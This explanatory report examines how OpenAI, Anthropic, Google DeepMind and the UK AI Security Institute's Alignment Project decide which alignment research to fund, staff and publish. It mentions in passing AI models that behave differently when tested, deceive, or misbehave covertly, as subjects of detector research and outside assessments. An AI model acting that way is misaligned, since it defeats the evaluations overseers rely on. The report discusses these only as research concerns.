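# How frontier AI developers choose alignment research and who decides what is funded

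## What is decided when an alignment agenda is funded

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. These models learn their behaviour from huge amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers, so a developer can build a very capable model without knowing exactly what it has learned to pursue. The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own alignment researchers. Universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies employ others, often with philanthropic funding.

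Alignment is one part of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one chapter on assessing risks and another on developing trustworthy systems, which covers work from specifying a system's purpose to verifying that it works as specified. Most alignment research falls under the second chapter, though alignment tests also help assess risks.

Funders approve individual positions and projects, but over the years it is usually whole agendas that grow or end. An alignment agenda is a line of research, pursued over several projects, with its own theory of what will work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts the technical work into about 70 agendas. It notes that the category is loose, since the work in an agenda may be grouped by similar methods, similar aims or shared leaders. Some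 agendas have a recognisable head who can ask for money, but others, including the largest, have no leader.

### Four agendas

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The method is based on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one.

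Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. In one branch, researchers break the network into interacting components, work out what each computes, and test their account by intervening on the components. According to Arb Research, the hope is that researchers could predict a model's behaviour in new situations and audit its alignment with high confidence.

Training-based methods change a model's behaviour by rewarding preferred answers, filtering the data, or training the model on a written statement of values. Most of the industry funds this work. Arb Research lists assumptions behind the main form of these methods, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that a model will find it hard to deceive without practice.

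Alignment theorists work on concepts and proofs. They ask what an agent is, whether a system that modifies itself would keep its goals, and what a training process could guarantee with unlimited data and computing power. A result may not be relevant to any product for years, if ever.

The four agendas rest on different beliefs about how hard alignment is, so funding decisions depend partly on what the evaluator (the person, panel or AI model that judges whether an agenda should get resources) believes. An evaluator who accepts the assumptions behind training-based methods has little reason to fund theory. One who rejects those assumptions may think that most of the industry's alignment budget goes to the easy part of the problem.

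### What an agenda needs

An alignment agenda inside a company needs salaried staff, computing power, access to unreleased models and permission to publish. Computing power means time on specialised chips, which the company also wants for training and running its products. Access to unreleased models often includes checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. Publishing lets outsiders check and build on results, and researchers' careers depend on it, but a paper may also reveal commercially valuable information.

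The resources needed vary by agenda. A theorist can do a lot with a salary and the freedom to publish. Interpretability researchers can start on small public models, but eventually they have to show that their tools work on frontier models. Work on training needs chips and a place in the company's own training process, where a failed experiment could delay a release. Scalable oversight needs human judges, and models capable enough that the judges struggle to evaluate their output.

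A surplus of one of these resources rarely makes up for a lack of another. Researchers without chips have to wait to run their experiments, and those with chips but no current checkpoints end up studying last year's model. Computing power also doesn't help if the team meant to use it is disbanded. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year, as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* recounts.

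Access and publication can likewise be decided separately. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour. According to Apollo's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI says it will give them selected unreleased models and training checkpoints. Under separate publication terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo is there to assess OpenAI's models rather than pursue its own agenda, but a research team's permission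 to study a model also leaves open what the team may disclose about it.

### Four decisions

Funding an alignment agenda within a company involves at least four decisions: who may propose an agenda, who screens the proposals, who commits the resources, and who renews them.

A researcher at a frontier company wants to know when in training a language model begins to represent internally that it is being tested, and whether a simple detector can identify this. She asks for two colleagues for a year, a modest share of the interpretability team's chips, checkpoints of the company's next model, and permission to publish the method.

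She can make the proposal because her company lets permanent researchers spend a few weeks on pilot studies, and hers produced a promising result on a small public model. A contractor with the same idea doesn't get that time, so nobody with the power to approve or reject the idea ever sees it. At some companies, being allowed to propose a project may be almost the same as being allowed to start it. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". But that remark is about the choice of topic, and a researcher who picks her own topic still has to get chips from somebody.

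Next, five senior colleagues screen nine short proposals and send three forward. They can give a proposal their attention but not money, so they judge it by its pilot result and by what they expect the people above them to like. They advise her to describe the detector as a defence against deceptive models, and she does.

Funding an agenda takes commitments from several people, each of whom controls one resource. The head of research grants the researcher the two posts. The group that allocates chips grants half of what she asked for. The security staff refuse her the training checkpoints because a leak would be damaging, and offer the finished, released model instead. The publication reviewers will decide when there is a paper to read. Each answer is reasonable on its own, and most sound like approval. But she wanted to find out when something appears during training, which she can't do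 with only the finished model, so the project that now has a budget is not the one she proposed.

Ten months later, a manager planning next year's posts asks whether the detector has found anything in a model that the company was about to release. It has not, because the researcher was never given such a model to examine, and the posts go to another team. She has no sponsor, someone who can keep an agenda funded on their own authority and who might have kept the work going for another year. The work lost its posts because she was refused the checkpoints, but the company's records will list it as a method that was funded and failed.

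### Ways of approving, and ways of being wrong

Three terms describe the approval rules that the researcher's proposal met at different stages. In a hierarchy, every evaluator must approve a proposal in turn, so any one of them can stop it. Her project could run as designed only if the head of research, the chip allocators and the security staff all agreed. In a polyarchy, any single evaluator can approve a proposal, as in a laboratory where each of six senior scientists may take up a newcomer's idea with their own team's chips. In a committee, a proposal passes when a set number of evaluators approve it, such as three of the five colleagues who did the screening.

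An organisation chart may not show whether a company is a polyarchy or a hierarchy. If senior scientists can each start a project but every project needs the same security officer's consent to use a new model, the company is a hierarchy for any agenda that depends on new models, though it remains a polyarchy for theoretical work that doesn't need them.

Evaluators can turn down an agenda that would have been worth funding (a false rejection), such as a detector that would have exposed a deceptive model before release. They can also fund an agenda that was not worth its cost (a false acceptance), such as a technique that, after two years of funding, works on the pilot model but not on anything larger. Requiring more approvals tends to reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, a trade-off that economists have modeled formally.

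False acceptances are also easier to notice than false rejections. A false acceptance leaves invoices, staff and a disappointing report, while a false rejection leaves at most a document, and the idea is reconsidered only if someone elsewhere makes it work. A manager who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore learn mostly to be stricter about what to fund.

### How many people the companies commit

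Staff numbers come closest to a public measure of the resources companies commit. The 2025 review by Arb Research puts the safety team at under 5% of all staff at Anthropic, under 3% at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. These are upper limits, so Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's shares may differ, and Anthropic's may be well below 5%. The match of figures to companies is inferred from neighbouring rows of the table, such as the one that lists OpenAI's target of March 2028 for automated research in the third column.

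The review covers December 2024 to November 2025. Its compilers gathered over 3,000 links, filtered them with the help of language models, curated the results by hand and asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check. These steps apply to papers and posts, and the methods section gives no procedure for counting staff. The compilers say they are not specialists in most of the material, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, which leaves them "off by some additional unknown factor". A commenter on the review pointed out that three works listed for one organisation, AE Studio, had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The staff shares are best treated as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

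Olson (2026) reports a newer count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026. Olson asked the companies for figures, got none, and turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373. According to the column's reprint in Mint, the firm counted generously, including people with generic job titles, participants in bug bounty programs and fellows on temporary contracts, but probably missed some relevant staff. The three companies that replied said the numbers were too low but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic added that all its key teams did safety work.

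The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on public information and could share its gaps. Anthropic's objection also has some merit, because the count depends on who is included. Arb Research itself estimates that, "in some sense", more than 500 full-time equivalents at the companies work on training-based alignment, mostly in the teams that refine models after their initial training. That is more than Glass.ai found for all safety work at four companies, and not far short of the roughly 600 that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates for technical AI safety everywhere. These figures cannot all be based on the same definition. For example, training a model to be honest and helpful can be classed as either alignment work or product work.

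Reorganisations make it even harder to separate safety research from capabilities research. Meta describes its safety work as integrated into its capabilities research, and *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, after both counts. Insiders can give narrower counts but rarely do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 remained. It is clear whom he was counting, and he knew the staff, but he had resigned and was critical of the company's direction.

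None of these counts shows how staff are divided among agendas or how much compute they have. Ten interpretability researchers with a large compute allocation may represent a bigger commitment than thirty without one.

### What outsiders can and cannot know

Companies publish some of their reasoning. The 2025 review by Arb Research lists public statements of approach for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only one researcher's personal views for OpenAI. Teams occasionally explain a change of course. For example, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, and announced that they were giving the tool lower priority. Such a post is good evidence of the team's reasons but weaker evidence of who had the authority to decide, and it exists only because the company allowed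 the team to publish it.

Formal safety policies offer little guidance on which research a company should fund, because they address how it should handle a dangerous model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such a policy. In METR's summary, the policies cover testing for severe risks, information security, safeguards on deployment and accountability practices.

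Publication counts show the broad direction of the work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and compared the output of five companies with that of six universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. But publication counts omit proposals rejected at screening and results that companies did not publish, and they give a cheap study the same weight as an expensive one.

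Press reports and staff accounts describe actual decisions most closely, but they are also the most disputed sources. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but that he believed it was his warnings about safety. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied any link to safety concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Outsiders can confirm the dismissals but have only the two sides' conflicting accounts of the motive.

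Outside scorecards grade whole companies, so they do not explain why interpretability got ten posts and theory got none. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic a C+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C in its latest safety index. Developers have also been disclosing less. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with computing resources among the major gaps.

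The records that would matter most here are missing: which proposals companies turned down, how they divided chips among agendas, who made the decisions and how they voted, and the reasons for each renewal or refusal. Without a list of rejected proposals, neither outsiders nor the company itself can estimate how often it turns down work it should have funded.

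## Who decides inside the companies

Companies don't publish the proposals they turn down, so the best guide to who can stop an alignment agenda is who manages the researchers and who controls the chips and models they need. Companies announce changes in these roles to their staff, and the announcements often reach reporters. Outsiders can learn from them who could refuse a proposal, but not how often anyone does. They also can't see informal power, such as that of a founder whose requests people are reluctant to refuse.

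Companies' published safety policies are less helpful because they cover models rather than research. A board committee may be able to halt a release but have no say in whether the interpretability team gets ten more researchers.

### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

Outsiders know most about OpenAI, partly because it reorganises so often. Zeff's Wired article, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026), describes the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the merger of July 2026. Chen gave Mia Glaese, who was already vice-president of research and head of alignment, the wider title of vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams now report to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had held the post since 2024 and was leaving the company. Glaese reports to Chen,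 according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary by aidatumpoint. Zeff's article doesn't confirm this, but it is likely, since Chen runs research and wrote the memo.

The change had a limited effect on alignment research because Glaese already led alignment as a research executive before July. Alignment proposals were probably already going through research management. The merger also gave her safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, described the earlier arrangement when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the case, he listed safety systems, alignment and Preparedness as separate groups, and also mentioned a model policy team and others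 that carry out investigations.

Separate groups can give a researcher a second chance. If the head of alignment had turned down the detector project described earlier, the researcher could have taken it to safety systems, which had its own head and could have used the detector in its evaluations. Stan describes Heidecke's work as covering both model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the two groups' interests overlapped. Both groups now answer to Glaese, so if she refuses a project, the researcher can't take it to the other group. It is unclear how much independence the safety teams had before this change, because Stan counts it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed them under a research lead.

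Kolter also said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with Glass.ai's count, which, excluding Anthropic, was only 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Either Glass.ai missed many people at OpenAI, or Kolter included some, such as investigators and policy writers, whom Glass.ai would have left out.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team dates from 2023 and covered risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026. The team had already changed leaders several times by then. Aleksander Madry, its first head, moved to AI reasoning work in mid-2024 (Infobae, 2026). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July and later left the post to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down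 abruptly*. When the merger became public in July 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had a head of Preparedness. This was Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February. He is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, citing the Financial Times.

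In its denial, OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. It gave ETV Bharat the same statement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web notes that the two accounts agree that senior people in existing teams now each look after one subject. It also concedes that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

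So the disagreement is largely about the word "team". OpenAI can say that Preparedness still exists because people do its work and share a manager, while the Financial Times can say that it is gone because the work no longer has its own unit. Either way, Jain now seems to be the lowest-ranking person responsible for all the catastrophic risks together, and she also runs the rest of safety systems. Chen made her interim head in July, and by August OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety". In *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Dent (2026) relays the reported motive, which was to simplify the company before it sells shares to the public.

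Preparedness assessed models and did not pursue its own alignment agenda. But a team that judges whether models are dangerous needs methods for doing so, so it is a natural sponsor for people developing them. Three specialists may each see the use of a better test for their own subject, but nobody is specifically responsible for a general method, such as a detector for models that behave differently under testing. Jain could sponsor that work if she has time. Several other possible sponsors have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Joshua Achiam (who had led mission alignment) and Sandhini Agarwal (who had led safety teams) among the summer's departures.

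### Madry's return

In October another senior figure took up safety questions. Madry, who had left OpenAI in May, announced that he was returning to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, apparently outside the reporting line from Jain to Glaese and Chen. Pachocki wrote that he had asked Madry back to work on the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should shape the company's strategy. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduces the posts, including one in which Altman thanked Madry for agreeing to "take this on".

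Infobae noted that neither Madry nor Pachocki gave Madry's formal title, and nobody outside the company knows whether he can hire people or assign chips. If he can, a researcher whom Glaese turns down can ask him instead, and OpenAI has moved slightly towards a polyarchy. If he only advises, his support helps a researcher only when Pachocki acts on it. The subjects Pachocki named are closer to strategy than to technical research, so Madry may have little interest in sponsoring an interpretability project.

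### Chips and topics at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in an October 2025 podcast interview how the company divided its chips. Altman and Fidji Simo, who then ran the applications business, set the split between research and products. Within research, Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Chen, the head of research, decided how to divide its share. A small operations team then moved the hardware around.

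Simo has since given up that job. Zeff reports that Brockman took over the product teams during her medical leave and is keeping them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI does not plan to replace her. If the procedure is otherwise the same, Altman and Brockman now set the split, and Brockman runs the side that competes with research for chips. An alignment agenda then depends on research as a whole getting enough chips and on Pachocki and Chen allocating some of them to alignment. Glaese can argue for her teams when Pachocki and Chen divide the research share, but by Brockman's account she does not control it.

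OpenAI's leaders have used this power over research unrelated to alignment. Dataconomy, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that early in 2026 the teams behind Sora, a video generator, and DALL-E, an image generator, had limited resources, and that OpenAI had wound down several projects outside language models. Chen replied that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research. In November OpenAI broke up its robotics team, sending the research to Chen and the applied and hardware work to Brockman. In *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, Ryan relays Fortune's report that Altman had urged staff to drop "side quests" while the company reallocated computing power. These cases show what can happen to research that the leadership considers marginal, and long-range alignment theory could easily look marginal to a company preparing to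 sell shares.

The freedom to choose topics that Altman described therefore helps researchers who need little computing power most. A theorist at OpenAI who doesn't have to ask for chips may find it easier to pursue her idea than an interpretability researcher would with a more popular one, though her manager could still move her to other work.

A job advertisement gives some idea of how OpenAI's managers run alignment work day to day. The *Research Program Manager, Alignment* would turn "fuzzy goals into clear plans, milestones, owners, decision points", and maintain decision memos and review loops. The role also covers fellowships and the publishing workflow. The advertisement describes what managers want, and the work may be much less orderly in practice. Still, the decision points suggest that an alignment project at OpenAI faces regular review even after its researcher has chosen the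 topic.

### Who can halt a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's formal vetoes apply to models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes a recommendation, which leadership may accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

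In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had given a model that rating, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, as Infobae reports. Such a pause may create sudden demand for alignment research that helps to end it. But the power to pause a model doesn't include the power to fund that research, and neither the advisory group nor the committee has a published role in choosing among research agendas. A researcher would not apply to the committee for staff, but the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their letter of protest to it, as The Indian Express reports, so they evidently saw it as the place to raise a safety concern.

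OpenAI's outside assessors, who include METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, have no announced veto over models or research. Their first task is to examine alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Goodfire is to place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse the internals of its models. If their tools find something that OpenAI's staff missed, the result could strengthen the case for an interpretability agenda, even though the assessors would have no vote on it.

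### Anthropic

Anthropic has said more about why it funds several agendas than about who makes those funding decisions. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, and it described a range of scenarios. In optimistic ones, existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, would be largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, alignment would take a great deal of scientific work but could succeed. In pessimistic ones, no method would control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn everyone else.

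The company responded with a portfolio of research directions, including interpretability, scalable oversight, the study of how models generalise from their training, and tests for dangerous behaviour. Spreading the work protects against misjudging how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, better training methods will produce results soonest. If it is very hard, tests that expose failures become more useful, because someone has to show that the usual methods don't work. Interpretability could help in either case, since it might reveal which is true.

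Anthropic listed research directions in the essay but did not say what share of the budget each would get, or what evidence would lead it to move people from one to another. It also argued that safety research depends on experiments with capable models, which favours empirical agendas over mathematical theory. A theorist could therefore accept the whole argument for a portfolio and still find that it had no place for their work. The company was far smaller in 2023, so the essay is better evidence of the reasoning it began with than of how it divides its staff now.

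Anthropic's research teams grew around a few prominent people. Chris Olah, one of the founders, built up interpretability. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced a team that would attack the company's own alignment techniques to show how they could fail. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined in May 2024 to work on scalable oversight and on automating alignment research. TechCrunch, citing an unnamed source, said at the time that Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, another founder and the chief science officer. Leaders with this much standing can probably keep an agenda going through a bad year. This is an inference from their positions, because Anthropic has not described how it appoints or removes team leads.

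In October 2024 Kaplan also became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the version of the policy published that month, he and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to go ahead. Anthropic committed to informing its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on such a decision. While that version was in force, Kaplan therefore had both a senior role in the science and a formal say over whether the resulting models were safe to use. OpenAI's 2026 merger similarly put research and safety together under Glaese, though her new post attracted much more comment.

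The trustees of Anthropic's Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Their influence on research is remote. The directors they elect can replace the chief executive, who can replace a head of research, who can change what gets funded. The powers Anthropic described when it introduced the Trust in 2023 don't include approving a research agenda or assigning chips. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

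Anthropic's board is one step closer to these decisions, since it can question the chief executive about research and approve the company's overall spending. It would be unusual for a board to choose between research methods, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic's does. A director who thought the company was neglecting alignment could press for more alignment research, but Kaplan, the team leads or whoever else allocates the new posts would still decide which agenda benefited.

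It is hard to tell how much freedom individual researchers have. Members of a team with a broad mandate, such as Hubinger's, can decide which technique to attack and how. But someone had to approve that mandate, and a researcher who wanted to work outside it would need a new manager or a persuasive pilot result.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have described setting their own priorities. In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The team was part of a larger safety and alignment organisation under Dragan, which also trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor.

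The three wrote that their main bets, on interpretability, on oversight of capable models and on testing for dangerous capabilities, did not necessarily add up to a systematic answer to the risk. The Google DeepMind team was therefore mapping the ways an AI system could become misaligned, and planned to use the map to find gaps in its research. Anthropic instead built its portfolio by asking how hard the problem might be and seeking some useful work for each answer. An evaluator who uses the map has a reason to fund an unfashionable topic if it fills a gap, and to turn down a promising one if three groups are already working on it.

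A longer plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, followed in April 2025. Shah and colleagues concentrated on deliberate misuse and misalignment, and preferred measures that developers could add to current methods of building AI. They reasoned that powerful systems might arrive soon and would probably resemble today's. That assumption is defensible, but it strongly influences which research is chosen. Work that would matter only after a change of method, or only if powerful AI were decades away, starts at a disadvantage.

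Both documents came from the people who do the research, which suggests that the team's leaders have real discretion over how to use their staff. But Google has not said publicly who decides how many people and chips the team receives. The company also uses the chips for its search engine, cloud customers and Gemini products, so competition for them extends beyond the laboratory.

Google DeepMind has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses risks from very capable systems and recommends precautions. Under the Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, these councils or a corresponding Google body were to review and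 approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability.

The councils can therefore object to a project, and their approval counts for the most dangerous models, but the company does not describe them as having a budget to start a research agenda. Legg is a partial exception because he was also the safety team's executive sponsor. In that role he could defend the team's research to senior management, and as head of a council he advised on precautions that the same research might supply.

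People inside a company can also block research at the publication stage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. This approval process is a hierarchy in the sense defined earlier, but it operates after the money has been spent. A safety paper may be easier to publish than one about making Gemini more capable, unless it describes a weakness in Gemini.

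### Integration or a separate line

Chen defended OpenAI's merger by telling Zeff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". The more practical reason he gave in his memo to staff was that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. Google had made a similar argument in April 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to be closer to the people who build the models.

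For some agendas, this is a strong argument. A new training method protects nobody until the people who train the company's models adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt one from colleagues whose work they have followed for months. Integration also removes some of the points at which different people can block a project. The researcher with the detector got her posts from one person but lost her checkpoints because of another. If both had reported to the same executive, she could have asked that executive to decide.

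The pressure Chen described is also the best reason for a separate line. Every release brings evaluations to run and faults to fix by a deadline. A manager responsible for both the release and the long-term research will be tempted to move people from the work that has no deadline. She could do this without caring any less about safety, since the next model's faults are a safety problem too. After a few such moves, the only agendas still fully staffed would be those useful for the next model. Theory would lose people early, as would any interpretability work that is years from producing a practical tool.

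Having separate heads of safety and research also makes their disagreements visible. If the head of safety wants chips that the head of research has promised to a training run, someone above them has to choose, and several people know about the choice. When one executive holds both posts, that person can settle the same conflict privately. aidatumpoint objects to the July merger on related grounds, arguing that the structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The objection would be stronger with an example of Glaese deciding against safety for the sake of research, but nobody has published one. Her background in alignment might equally make her a better advocate for safety than a separate safety chief with less influence over the people who train models.

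A separate reporting line for alignment research can fail too. Its head may have a budget but still depend on someone else to allocate the chips, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team despite having promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Distance from the training teams also makes it easier for those teams to ignore the research results. Comparing a company before and after a reorganisation gives little evidence of which arrangement works better, because OpenAI has changed its structure, leaders and speed of release at the same time.

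A company could give alignment researchers both access to models and control of a budget. It could seat them with the teams that train its models and give their head a fixed number of staff positions and chips that nobody may borrow for a release. The case for separation is stronger for those who judge whether a model is safe enough to release, because they may have to tell the head of research that it isn't ready, which is harder if that person is their boss.

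### Who can say yes and who can say no

| Company and decision | Who can say yes | Who can say no | How well sourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff for alignment research | Glaese, and probably Chen above her; perhaps Pachocki for work with Madry | Glaese, and probably Chen | Good for Glaese, from a staff memo seen by Zeff. Weaker for Chen, from aidatumpoint. Madry's authority is unknown |
| OpenAI: chips | Pachocki and Chen within research; Altman and probably Brockman for the total | The same people | Fair: Brockman's interview of 2025, plus an inference about who replaced Simo |
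| OpenAI: releasing a model | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The leadership, or the board's Safety and Security Committee | Good: company policy and a commitment to Delaware's attorney general, both from 2025 |
| Anthropic: alignment research | Probably the team leads and the chief science officer | Probably the same people; the board and Trust only indirectly | Weak: announcements and one unnamed source from 2024. No public account of who divides the chips |
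| Anthropic: going ahead with a model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Either of them | Good for October 2024, from company policy; the veto for each is inferred |
| Google DeepMind: alignment research | The safety team's leaders, within the staff and chips they have | Those leaders, and senior management through the budget | Fair on priorities, from the team's own accounts of 2024 and 2025. Nothing public on chips |
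| Google DeepMind: response to a dangerous model | The internal councils or a corresponding Google body | The same bodies | Good for February 2025, from company policy |

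## Who decides on grants for research outside the companies

Suppose two mathematicians want to work out when an AI system that modifies itself would keep its goals. No company will hire them to do it, because the results would not help with its next model. But they don't need a company's chips or unreleased models, and a government institute, a foundation or a rich individual could support them for a year or more with about £200,000. Outside money would help the researcher with the detector less, since no outside funder can give her the checkpoints that her company's security staff refused.

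### The Alignment Project

The mathematicians could apply to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund had grown to over £27 million by the time ministers announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the department that runs AISI. The money comes from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

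UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose which projects to fund. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff helped them improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

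A proposal had to pass every stage, so the procedure is a hierarchy in the sense defined earlier. The initial screening was by far the hardest stage. At most one in eight applications passed it, whereas about three in five full proposals succeeded. AISI turned down about 700 ideas before the applicants had written full proposals, so if it missed a good agenda, it probably did so at this stage. Staff may have helped rescue some good ideas that applicants had explained badly, but only if those ideas had already passed the screening.

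The mathematicians might worry about the "actionability" criterion, since nobody may be able to use their proof for years. But the list of winners is encouraging, because it includes work in mathematics and learning theory. AISI highlighted a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues on how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory affect its behaviour. Another project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make training more predictable.

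An advisory board of seven also guides the fund's direction. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, is another. In statements on the website of The Alignment Project, Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln both praise its search for provable guarantees, so a mathematical proposal should find some sympathy. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes the board as leading the project, but AISI's account of the selection mentions only the reviewers and the moderation board. The advisers probably have more influence over which topics the fund invites than over which applicants win. (One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded.)

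Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, occasionally more, and may also get computing power and expert support. The mathematicians' £200,000 is well within that range.

### OpenAI's contribution

OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money lets AISI support more of the projects that had already passed review, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

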